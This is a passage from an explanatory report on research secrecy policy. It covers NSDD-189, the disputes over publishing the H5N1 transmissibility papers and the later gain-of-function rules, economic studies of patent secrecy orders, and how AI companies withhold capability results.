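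If research met all four criteria, officials could consider classifying it if it would demonstrably lead to military products soon. For the few remaining cases, which the panel called "gray areas", it suggested written agreements with at most two conditions. The government could bar citizens of certain countries from working on the project, though not from the campus or its classes. It could also ask to see manuscripts when the authors sent them to a publisher. It would then have sixty days to request changes but, as in the voluntary review of cryptography papers, could not order them.

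The panel also said, as safeguards, that officials should keep a running count of the restrictions they imposed and should not use export rules to deal with gray areas in government-funded university research.

### What the directive says

President Ronald Reagan signed NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, in September 1985. The directive is about a page long and cites the Corson panel's finding that universities were a minor source of leaks.

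NSDD-189 defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". Proprietary research, industrial development, design and production fall outside the definition, even when they are harmless. The definition depends on whether scientists usually share such results, not on how abstract or safe the work is, so an experiment that makes a virus more dangerous can be fundamental research.

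The products of this research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the mechanism is classification. Each agency must decide whether to classify a project before it awards the grant or contract, and must review its grants periodically afterwards. Many universities refuse classified work, and an early decision lets them turn a project down before any students' dissertations depend on it.

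The directive left out the panel's gray areas, including the sixty-day reviews and limits on foreign participants, so on paper it gave scientists more protection than the panel had asked for.

The protection has an exception, however. The directive's final sentence forbids restrictions on "the conduct or reporting" of unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called this a loophole. It drew attention to the memorandum sent to Cabinet officers with the directive, which stressed that agencies could still use their legal powers over unclassified information and did not advise caution in using them.

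Lewis Branscomb, the chief scientist of IBM, noticed the same exception but was more hopeful. In the American Institute of Physics's November 1985 editorial *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, he welcomed the directive as a milestone. He warned that the export control laws gave agencies a second, "more subtle" way to restrict research besides classification, and that scientists would have to watch how officials rewrote the export regulations. Some exception was unavoidable, since a president cannot cancel an act of Congress by directive. But Reagan could have told agencies to interpret those laws narrowly when applying them to science.

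The directive also covers only federally funded research. It gives no protection to companies that fund their own research and places no duties on them. Even scientists with federal grants are protected only by a president's instruction to his officials, which a later president can withdraw.

### How the exceptions grew

The first serious conflict after the Cold War concerned satellites. In the late 1990s Congress moved all satellites, including scientific ones, from the Commerce Department's export rules to the State Department's stricter rules for weapons. COGR's *The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research* (2001), a paper from an association of research universities, reports that a university might then need a licence for every foreign student who worked on a research satellite. It adds that to apply, the university had to register as a supplier of defense goods or services, which came close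 to admitting that its work was not fundamental research.

The two sets of rules also differed in what they exempted. The arms export rules exempted published research data but not the equipment and processes used to produce it. A foreign astronomer could read the results without a licence but might need one to help build the instrument.

According to COGR, scientists whose work involved satellites were turning down invitations to speak abroad and refusing visits from foreign colleagues. NASA contracts for unclassified studies of propulsion and turbulence had also included access restrictions. COGR was lobbying for a change and did not count the researchers affected, but its examples show how an export rule can discourage work that it does not forbid.

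In November 2001, after the September 11 attacks, Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, wrote that the directive remained in effect. Within months, though, officials sought tighter control. In March 2002 the president's chief of staff, Andrew Card, told agencies to check whether they were improperly disclosing government information, especially about weapons of mass destruction. Congressional Research Service (2004) reports that the Defense Department issued a draft regulation that month that would have extended its information controls to basic and applied research.

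Agencies also used labels such as "sensitive but unclassified", which imposed secrecy without formal classification. In a 2008 article quoted in FAS's *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*, former defense official Jacques Gansler and former MIT vice president Alice Gast wrote that a growing number of projects carried the label, which limited what scientists could publish and kept foreign-born researchers out.

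In June 2008 John Young, the under secretary of defense who oversaw research, ordered the department not to restrict the results of unclassified fundamental research. In May 2010 his successor, Ashton Carter, issued a nearly identical order. Aftergood (2010), in *DoD Affirms Policy on Open Research*, could not tell why Carter thought a second order was needed. One likely reason is that parts of the department were not following the first. Carter also told program managers not to structure or manage fundamental research projects in ways that made them subject to export controls.

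Both orders supported openness but widened the exception. The 1985 directive allowed restrictions only where statutes provided for them. Young allowed them where a "statute, regulation, or Executive Order" required it, and Carter used similar words. Congress has to pass a statute, but the executive branch can write regulations and executive orders itself, so under the newer wording it could create exceptions to its own policy.

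President Barack Obama issued an executive order in November 2010 that replaced more than a hundred agency labels with a single system, "controlled unclassified information". Each category must rest on a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy, so officials can no longer invent their own labels. This reduced the confusion that Gansler and Gast had described. But it also made permanent a level of control between secret and public, which the 1985 directive had tried to avoid for fundamental research. If a contract requires a laboratory to protect its results under the system, the laboratory can no longer publish them freely, and the work may no longer count as fundamental research.

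### Research security and the directive's status in 2026

Since about 2020, the government has worried less about what American scientists publish and more about whom they work with. NSPM-33, a presidential memorandum of January 2021, told research funding agencies to require fuller disclosure from applicants. According to PubKGroup's *White House Guidance on Implementing NSPM 33*, agencies must also examine the security measures of the institutions they fund. The main concern is that China may gain from American research through undisclosed jobs, grants or partnerships.

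The Defense Department, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, has gone furthest. Since June 2023, its policy has been to review the security risks of fundamental research proposals it has selected for funding. Its reviewers use a table of risk factors, last updated in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026). The Department of War (2026) describes the table as an aid for deciding what measures a project needs to reduce its risks.

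In January 2026 the Department of War barred companies on an official list of Chinese military companies from receiving its grants for fundamental research, and ordered a central record of risk reviews, according to its announcement. It later ordered audits of institutions it funds, and ExecutiveGov reports that these are aimed at relationships with listed foreign organizations. A section of Senate bill S. 4784 would write the department's research security program into law, according to the tracking site Bill Sponsor.

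These rules leave scientists free to publish their results. It is less clear whether the rules comply with the directive, which protects the "conduct" of research as well as its reporting, because a rule about who may join a project affects how the research is conducted. The government can answer that Congress required many of the measures. For example, the department's list of foreign institutions of concern is based on a defense act for 2019, so it falls within the directive's exception for statutes.

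The rules also fit the Corson panel's view that know-how leaks through people more than through papers. But the panel wanted such limits only for technologies that met all four criteria, while the current reviews cover fundamental research proposals in general.

Nobody seems to have formally revoked NSDD-189, but the government has not prominently reaffirmed it in 2025 or 2026, as it did earlier in Rice's letter and the two Pentagon memoranda. The directive's influence is clearest in other rules. The Commerce Department's export regulations, as of August 2026, still exempt fundamental research and define it in much the same words. The Department of War still treats fundamental research as a separate category. The government has mostly kept the directive's core promise not to censor unclassified results, but not its broader promise to leave the conduct of research alone.

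### The bird flu papers

The Corson panel and the officials who wrote NSDD-189 had the Soviet military in mind. Wallerstein, the panel's staff consultant, recalled after the 2001 attacks that the panel had noted that other adversaries might raise different problems but had not pursued the point. By the 1990s, he said, officials could see that biotechnology might greatly help terrorists, or countries such as Iraq and North Korea, get weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

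The hardest test came from two experiments on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infected people but had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. It did not spread easily from person to person, and scientists disagreed about whether it ever could. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered the virus and passed it from ferret to ferret until it could travel between them through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison made a hybrid of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic flu virus, and the hybrid also spread between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets because the disease affects them much as it affects people.

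The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, had paid for both projects. The work was unclassified, and the scientists had always meant to publish it. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's team submitted its own to *Nature*.

Officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to read the manuscripts. The Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* explains that the government had set up this board because recent worrying papers, many of them in biology, fell outside the areas that classification and export control traditionally covered. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could not enforce this, and neither could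 the NIH unless somebody classified the work.

Classification would have been a poor solution. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference, and his laboratory was in another country. The people who most needed the details, such as health officials watching for dangerous mutations in Asia, had no American security clearances.

The board's plan had a similar difficulty, because it required a way to give the full papers only to scientists and health officials with a good reason to see them. Someone would have had to decide who qualified in many countries, and trust thousands of people not to pass the papers on. American officials did not find a workable system. The papers could also have lost the export exemption for published research if they were restricted. In February 2012, flu experts and officials meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in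 full after a delay.

In March the board reconsidered revised versions of the papers and voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's and twelve to six for publishing Fouchier's. The authors had explained their results more clearly, including that none of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had died. Board members had also heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help countries watch for them in wild viruses. The majority concluded that the papers would not immediately enable anyone to misuse the research.

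The Dutch government then objected that sending Fouchier's revised paper to an American journal was an export of sensitive knowledge, which required a licence under European Union rules. Those rules exempt basic scientific research, but officials did not think the exemption applied. Fouchier threatened to publish without a licence, then applied for one under protest and received it in April 2012. *Nature* printed Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* printed Fouchier's in June.

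Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that it had never needed a licence. A Dutch court ruled against it in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015, leaving the question open. The Dutch government was the only one to require official permission for either paper, although the US government had funded the research and worried about it for months.

The Corson criteria would not have justified restricting the papers either. The experiments had no obvious use to an army, since a contagious flu virus would infect the attacker's own population. The United States was also not the only source, because one of the two laboratories was Dutch. The criteria measured what a rival military might gain, but the board was worried about terrorism or a laboratory accident, either of which could harm every country.

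### From reviewing papers to refusing grants

Redacting a paper also does not reduce the risk that a virus escapes from the laboratory that made it. Flu researchers recognised this in January 2012, when they agreed to pause such experiments. As Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the pause lasted until January 2013, and the government issued new rules for this research the following month.

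The government had already begun to act in March 2012, the day before the board changed its mind about the papers. A new policy told agencies to review the research they funded for certain risky experiments on fifteen dangerous pathogens and toxins. If officials could not reduce the risks in other ways, they could ask the scientists to redact their papers voluntarily, classify the work in accordance with NSDD-189, or stop funding it. The policy kept to the 1985 rule on publication, but the power to withdraw funding gave agencies a stronger tool, since few laboratories can carry on without their grants.

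Later policies relied more on that tool. In September 2014 the government issued rules that required universities to screen their own projects from September 2015. In October 2014 it paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous. The pause lasted until December 2017, when a system of special reviews replaced it. In May 2024 the Biden administration merged the separate policies into one. According to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the new policy would put more studies through special review but was narrower than a proposal from the year before.

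That policy never took effect. It was due to begin on May 6, 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On May 5, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which required officials to replace the policy within 120 days. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which alters a pathogen or toxin to make it more harmful or easier to spread.

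The deadline passed without a new policy. In September, Reason (2025) quoted Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH and was disappointed that no policy had appeared. Laboratories were under a suspension for over a year with no settled rules for ending it. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, puts the number of suspended projects at forty, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

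The replacement, U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, 2026. The director of the NIH called it the first explicit government-wide ban on dangerous gain-of-function research in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Agencies may not fund work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if it could also seriously harm society. The outcomes are:

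- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from reversed versions of life's molecules;
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
- making it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an agent that has died out.

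Both bird flu projects set out to learn whether H5N1 could spread among mammals, so they would almost certainly be ineligible today. If a project only might lead to one of these outcomes, a single outside review body must examine it before an agency can fund it. Scientists who unexpectedly get a prohibited result must stop and report it within 24 hours. Those who don't, and their institutions, can lose federal funding for up to five years.

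The policy covers what scientists may publish in much less detail. Journals "should consider" setting up reviews for risky manuscripts, and editors "could consider" treating them more strictly than usual. But a project that passes the outside review must follow an approved plan for reducing its risks, which can include telling publishers about a paper before submission and other limits on sharing information. An agency can therefore make such limits a condition of the grant. NSDD-189 is not among the four earlier policies that the new one lists as replaced, so both now apply to the same research. Officials could defend such conditions under NSDD-189's exception for statutes, because the policy cites a 2022 act of Congress that required a review of the old rules, but it is unclear whether that act authorizes limits on publication.

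The ban does not cover purely computational work, such as using software to design a new pathogen, unless it involves a listed foreign country or organization. The White House plans to have a group of agencies monitor research that combines biology with AI. Private research without federal money also remains largely unrestricted. According to the policy, stopping all the dangerous work would take new legislation.

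Many scientists think the definitions are too loose. The American Society for Microbiology supports strong oversight, but argued in ASM (2026) that shutting down research in such broadly defined categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, as saying the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the microbiology society said the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

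Much depends on how agencies apply the policy. They had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the outside review body are in place.

### Does the rule need a middle ground?

Supporters of NSDD-189 value it because it is simple. Branscomb called classification a "clear-cut, well-understood process" and thought science was especially vulnerable to unpredictable rules. If officials want to keep a result secret, they have to say so openly, follow a procedure and accept that many universities will refuse the work. This discourages them from restricting research on a vague suspicion. The history of "sensitive but unclassified" labels and satellite rules supports this argument. Once officials had an easier way to restrict research, they applied it to subjects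 as harmless as turbulence, and scientists who were unsure of the rules avoided even what was legal.

The bird flu dispute supports the opposite argument. Officials did not want to classify the result or let everyone have it, and the directive gave them no power over it except classification. They had to ask an advisory board for an opinion and hope that *Science* and *Nature* would follow it. The journals did wait, so the lack of a legal power did not cause a disaster. But they had reputations to protect and dealt with the government in good faith, and an author who wanted to publish at once could have put the paper online.

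It is less clear that a legal power to redact would have helped. The board's first plan failed because nobody could work out how to share the details with the right people, and a law would not have solved that. The decision also came after the experiments were finished and many people knew the results. Officials who review a proposal can change an experiment or refuse to fund it before there is anything to hide, which can also reduce the risk of an accident. Such review was the sensible part of the shift towards controlling grants, and it follows the directive's principle that agencies should decide before they award the money.

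Such reviews still cannot catch everything. The NSA read the grant proposal that led to RSA and saw no danger in it. The Corson panel's sixty-day review might have been a reasonable compromise for unexpected results, because it gave officials time to make their case but left the decision with the authors. The bird flu papers had no such sixty-day arrangement and waited much longer. Yet an agency that put this modest condition in an ordinary research grant today would seem to violate NSDD-189 unless a statute allowed it.

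## How much does secrecy slow later research?

It is impossible to measure how many years secrecy delayed fusion research, because no similar field was working in the open for comparison. To estimate how much secrecy slows research, economists look for events that kept some results secret and left similar ones open, then compare how much later research built on each. Two of the most direct studies use American patents.

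### How a secrecy order works

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly. In return, the inventor must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it. Near the end of the First World War, Congress first let the patent office withhold a patent and order the invention kept secret. Congress revived this power in July 1940 and continued it in peacetime with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951.

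Patent office staff screen new applications against a list of sensitive technologies. The current list is secret, according to *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026). The most recent list the public can read dates from 1971 and includes chemical warfare agents, but also solar generators and inflatable boats. If an application looks sensitive, the office shows it to the defense agencies, any of which can require a secrecy order.

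USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025) describes three types of patent secrecy order, some much stricter than others. The mildest lets the inventor use the technical data widely but forbids any disclosure that would amount to an illegal export. Another requires the inventor to handle classified data as the government would, and a general order covers the remaining cases. Examiners continue to assess the application, but the office cannot grant the patent until the order ends.

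Inventors can ask the agency that requested the secrecy order for compensation. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, if the two sides cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair. An inventor who violates the order can lose the patent and any claim to payment. Nestor quotes a 1980 congressional report that called the right to compensation "more illusory than real".

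At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Agencies obtained 356 new orders that year, up from 45 in fiscal 2020, and lifted 40. The Navy and Air Force accounted for 281 of the new orders. *Your patent sucks*, a recorded discussion, gives an unofficial total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025. The 2024 total equals about 1% of the roughly 600,000 applications the office receives each year, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025).

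Most secrecy orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors, but private inventors received 76 new ones in the five years to 2024. These are called "John Doe" orders, and George Davida received an early one in 1978. They are the most constitutionally doubtful orders because they silence people who never agreed to keep a secret. Nestor argues that secrecy orders have also become less effective since 2013, when a change in patent law widened the exceptions for inventors who publish before they apply.

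### The secret patents of the Second World War

During World War II, the US patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, on roughly one in 25 applications, in fields including radar and synthetic rubber. In the peak year for cryptography, orders covered 71 percent of the cryptography applications that later became patents. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) uses these orders to study how secrecy affects later invention.

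His main measure was citations. Examiners assessing an application list the earlier patents closest to it, so a frequently cited patent probably had many successors. But simply comparing secret patents with open ones would be misleading, because officials chose important inventions to keep secret. These eventually collected over one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year, which could make secrecy seem to help research.

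Gross got around this problem by comparing patents that had been kept secret for different lengths of time. On November 30, 1945, the patent office lifted nearly all the secrecy orders at once, except for a group that mostly concerned atomic energy. An application from 1940 could therefore have spent five years in secret, but one from the spring of 1945 only a few months. For each application year, Gross measured the citation gap between secret patents and open patents in the same field, then compared the gaps for early and late applications. If officials applied the same standard throughout the war, as their records suggest, the importance of the inventions they chose should affect every year's gap equally.

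Inventions kept secret for longer had fewer successors, but only when their inventors worked outside the government's wartime research programme. Among these inventors' secret patents, those from 1945, which were secret for less time, were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those from 1940. The difference was clearest in whether a patent received a first or second citation, and Gross could not detect one among heavily cited patents. He found no effect for the programme's contractors, who could get permission to share inventions with military suppliers.

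Two checks support the result. Inventions that officials considered for secrecy but left open did not show the pattern. Firms' citations of their own patents did not show it either, as expected, because a secrecy order does not hide an invention from the firm that made it.

Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret ones. Later patents cited the long-secret and briefly secret inventions about equally. So inventors had not forgotten the secret ideas, but some early follow-up work seems never to have happened.

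Secrecy also changed what firms worked on. By Gross's estimate, a firm whose wartime applications in a field all became secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in the late 1940s than a firm with almost no secret applications. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small firms. Some firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents. Others had lost the chance to sell their inventions, so the damage came partly from lost business as well as from hidden knowledge. Du Pont's product catalogues of 1944 and 1946, for example, contain almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents.

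The orders seem to have kept the inventions out of print. New technical words from the titles of secret patents did not become much more common in books and other patents until 1945. This evidence cannot show whether foreign spies had learned about the inventions.

Gross could not count the work that secrecy prevented during the war, when the loss may have been largest, because the patent office did not print examiners' citations until February 1947. But the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, so the total effect on American invention may have been small. He had no good comparison group with which to test this.

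### Secrecy orders since 1982

De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, compared secrecy with openness, rather than longer secrecy with shorter secrecy. They studied patent applications from 1982 to 2000 that received secrecy orders the government later lifted. Because nobody can cite a secret patent, they looked at the older patents that the secret inventions had built on.

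Suppose two similar antenna patents from 1985 have been cited equally often by 1989. That year, one inventor improves the first antenna and another improves the second. The Navy has the first improvement made secret, while the second is published. If published improvements encourage further work, the second 1985 patent should be cited more often than the first from then on.

The researchers applied this reasoning to 505 older patents behind secret inventions and 1,244 behind open ones. They matched the patents by field, year, whether the owner was American, and the number of citations before the secrecy order. They used only orders that lasted more than three years, because patents at the time usually stayed unpublished for about two years even without one.

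While the orders were in force, the patents behind secret inventions received about 1.35 fewer citations each. De Rassenfosse and colleagues report this as a 41 percent fall, using the average for both groups together as the baseline. Against the open group's average of 3.72, the fall is about 36 percent. A statistical model better suited to counts gives 29 percent. When they counted later patents with similar wording instead of citations, the shortfall was about a quarter of the average, or about half if they counted only the closest matches. A stricter way of choosing the comparison patents also put the shortfall in citations at about half the average. All of these estimates show a shortfall, but its size depends heavily on the method.

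Orders lasting less than a year had no detectable effect, as expected if delayed publication causes the fall, since they hardly delayed it. The fall also appeared among firms without defense contracts, so it is unlikely to be explained entirely by defense companies continuing to invent but filing fewer patents. It was concentrated among inventors more than 500 kilometres away. Those nearby may hear of new ideas through colleagues, while distant inventors depend more on what they can read.

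### How the losses add up

The table uses the study's averages to show what such a fall means over several years. It gives the number of citations received per 100 older patents in each group after the secrecy order began.

| Period ending | Behind open inventions | Behind secret inventions | Missing citations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| When the secret patent was published | 372 | 233 | 139 |
| Three years later | 528 | 321 | 207 |
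| Five years later | 623 | 367 | 256 |

The secret group fell further behind after publication, gaining 134 citations over the next five years while the open group gained 251. If secrecy had only postponed research, the secret group should have caught up. Nearly half of the total shortfall arose after publication, so counting only the benefits lost during the years of secrecy would leave out much of the harm.

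A single later patent might have cited several of the 100, so the 256 missing citations may represent fewer than 256 missing inventions. The table stops after five years, so it doesn't show whether the secret group eventually caught up. Gross's wartime results suggest that the rate of new work recovers, but not that inventors make up the work they missed.

### When access changes for other reasons

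Secrecy orders stop inventors from publishing, selling and often even discussing their work. Other studies isolate changes in access under milder restrictions, and most also find that access affects later research.

Before the internet, an inventor who wanted to read patents often had to visit a library that held them. Furman, Nagler and Watzinger studied the patent libraries that opened across the United States from 1975 in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (2021). After a library opened, local patenting rose by 8 to 20 percent compared with similar regions. The effect disappeared once patents were online, which suggests that access to the documents had caused the increase. But cities that obtained a library might also have been growing in ways the comparison missed.

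*Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018) studies a change in the law that made the patent office publish most applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed in late November 2000. Previously, an application could stay secret until the office granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. De Rassenfosse and colleagues report that this study and another on the same change both found substantial increases in the flow of information from patents.

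In biology, Heidi Williams studied genes that the company Celera sequenced before the public Human Genome Project did. Celera sold access to its data and restricted how customers could use it until the public project sequenced the same genes, at most about two years later. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), Williams found 20 to 30 percent less later research and product development on Celera's genes than on genes that had been public from the start. Scientists might have found Celera's genes less interesting anyway, so she also tracked individual genes as they became public and found that research on them increased.

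Patents on genes seem to have done less harm. Bhaven Sampat and Williams found in 2019 that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later research. A likely reason is that a patent restricts the use of an invention but makes its description public, while Celera's contracts restricted access to the data.

DuPont controlled important kinds of genetically engineered mice and placed conditions on scientists who wanted to use them. In the late 1990s the NIH negotiated agreements that made the mice much easier for academics to use. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray et al., 2016) compares later research on these mice with research on engineered mice that the agreements did not cover. Research on the newly available mice increased, and much of the growth came from scientists exploring new directions. A laboratory that shares a result only with established experts might lose this kind of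 work, because it cannot know in advance who will find an unexpected use for the result.

The largest break in scientific exchange came with the First World War. Journals arrived late or not at all, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its allies. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from home. The first group's output of papers in top journals fell further, and it produced less Nobel-nominated work. The decline was twice as large for scientists who depended on the top 1 percent of research as for those who depended on the top 3 percent. War disrupted science in many other ways, but this pattern suggests that withholding a few exceptional results can do unusual harm to later research.

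### Why the true cost could be higher or lower

These estimates may be too high for a laboratory that publishes its main finding and withholds only the method. A secrecy order can hide the whole invention, and the inventor also loses the profit that would have paid for more research. Scientists who cannot pursue one idea may do equally useful work on another, which counting citations to the first idea would miss. De Rassenfosse and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to voluntary secrecy, and when AI companies withhold results, they mostly do so by choice. A company can still build products with a secret method, and some research has found that stronger trade-secret protection encourages firms to invest more.

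The estimates may also be too low. Patent citations miss unpatented medical treatments, scientific papers and products. The study of peacetime orders counts only later work that cited the older patents, so it misses anything that would have built on the secret invention alone. It also could not include inventions that are still secret. If those are the most important ones, hiding them may have slowed later research more than hiding the inventions the government eventually released.

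The average loss from secrecy is a poor guide to the loss from withholding the next dangerous result, because officials do not choose which inventions to keep secret at random. Gross's citation figures suggest that they tend to choose inventions that unusually many later ones could build on, so withholding one may slow later research more than withholding a typical result would. But those later inventions may also be unusually dangerous. Many of the secret patents in the peacetime study concerned radar, ammunition and explosives. If an order prevented someone from designing a better explosive, the missing citation would count in the study as a loss from secrecy, although preventing that design may have been exactly what the Navy wanted.

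None of these studies estimates how much harm secrecy prevented. Economists can count the patents and papers that appear after a result becomes public, but they have no comparable record of attacks that never happened. A 30 or 40 percent fall in later work could be justified if secrecy prevented a catastrophe, or pointless if foreign governments already knew the secret.

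## Which AI capability results are withheld, and for how long does it help?

AI companies mostly decide for themselves which capability results to publish, and the leading ones have become much more secretive since 2019. That year OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using a computer security term for coordinated disclosure. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how critics used the comparison with computer security against the company. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two Brown students who rebuilt the model, said that security researchers often wait only about a month. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first said that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one in full, he accepted that they could be dangerous but said that defenders needed the tools.

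The Brown students used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and published their version in August 2019, six months after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Nobody can tell whether the delay prevented misuse or there was little to prevent.

In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, published six recommendations on responsible publication. It asked researchers to discuss possible harms in their papers, research leaders to consider risks early in a project, and conferences to review risky papers separately. It left the people who had a particular result to decide whether to publish it.

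OpenAI went much further in March 2023. Its technical report on GPT-4 gave test scores but left out the model's size, its training data, the computing power used and the training method. The company cited competition and safety as reasons, though Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important as competition.

### What companies withhold now

Google DeepMind, which had a strong academic tradition, has also tightened its publication rules. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), that the company held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher doubted that the company would now release the 2017 papers on the transformer, the design behind almost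 all large language models. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, management blocked some papers altogether, including ones with sensitive information about its Gemini models. DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year and that the new process told researchers early what they could publish, according to the blog joshuaberkowitz.us.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a broader measure, in which academic researchers score companies on how much they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the two averages are not strictly comparable because the researchers changed some questions and added some companies. Companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power and how people used the models. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can sell AI models and still disclose a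 great deal, though IBM was not competing to build the most capable model.

In November 2026 OpenAI published a kind of result that companies rarely share. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well 13 of the company's models predict text they have not seen, using a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Language models first learn by predicting the next piece of text, a stage called pretraining. A lower perplexity means better predictions (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

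These scores do not show a rival how to train a better model, but they do suggest which stage of training to work on. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that pretraining had hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must therefore have come from later stages of training. A rival could also infer from the recent drop that investing in pretraining is worthwhile again.

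Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepted that the record would help competitors but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He wanted companies to adopt common limits based partly on this measure, and to pass each limit only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve in response, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

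### Commercial secrecy and secrecy for safety

Outsiders cannot tell from a paper's absence whether the company was protecting the public or its profits, but they can consider who needed the withheld information. OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 while hiding its size and training method. A fraudster who wanted to write convincing e-mails needed only the access, so the secrecy mainly protected OpenAI from competitors, who needed the method. DeepMind's embargo looks similar, since it applied to "strategic" papers.

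Secrecy for safety should look different from the outside. The company would withhold the dangerous detail and publish the rest, as Google's researchers did with their quantum circuits. It would tell people who could prepare a defence and explain what would have to change before it published the detail. A company that does none of these things may still have good reasons for secrecy, but outsiders have no evidence of them.

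The two motives can also lead to the same decision. A competitor that learns a method may release its own model's weights, and then nobody can enforce safeguards on the copies. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Keeping a training method from competitors can thus protect the public too, but a company can make this argument for any commercial secret it has.

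### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework compares how much publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. The first factor is whether attackers could discover the result independently. This matters more if attackers share what they know, because one capable group can then supply many others.

Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Some never read research papers. Others might understand a paper but lack the money or other skills to apply it. Defensive research can help attackers if they can adapt it for an attack, as they could with the detector for Grover's fake news.

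Defenders likewise gain little from a result they already had or could not use. Publication can alert them to a danger, but this adds little if the danger is already obvious. Its value also depends on how many people will work on a remedy, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. Publication can do more good or more harm when the possible damage is larger, so disclosing a flaw in Facebook matters more than disclosing the same flaw in a small website.

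Shevlane and Dafoe apply this to a case in which criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone. People recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change that. A detector might help, but someone would have to monitor private calls, pay for the computing and deal with false alarms. Better voice-copying software would therefore help attackers more than defenders.

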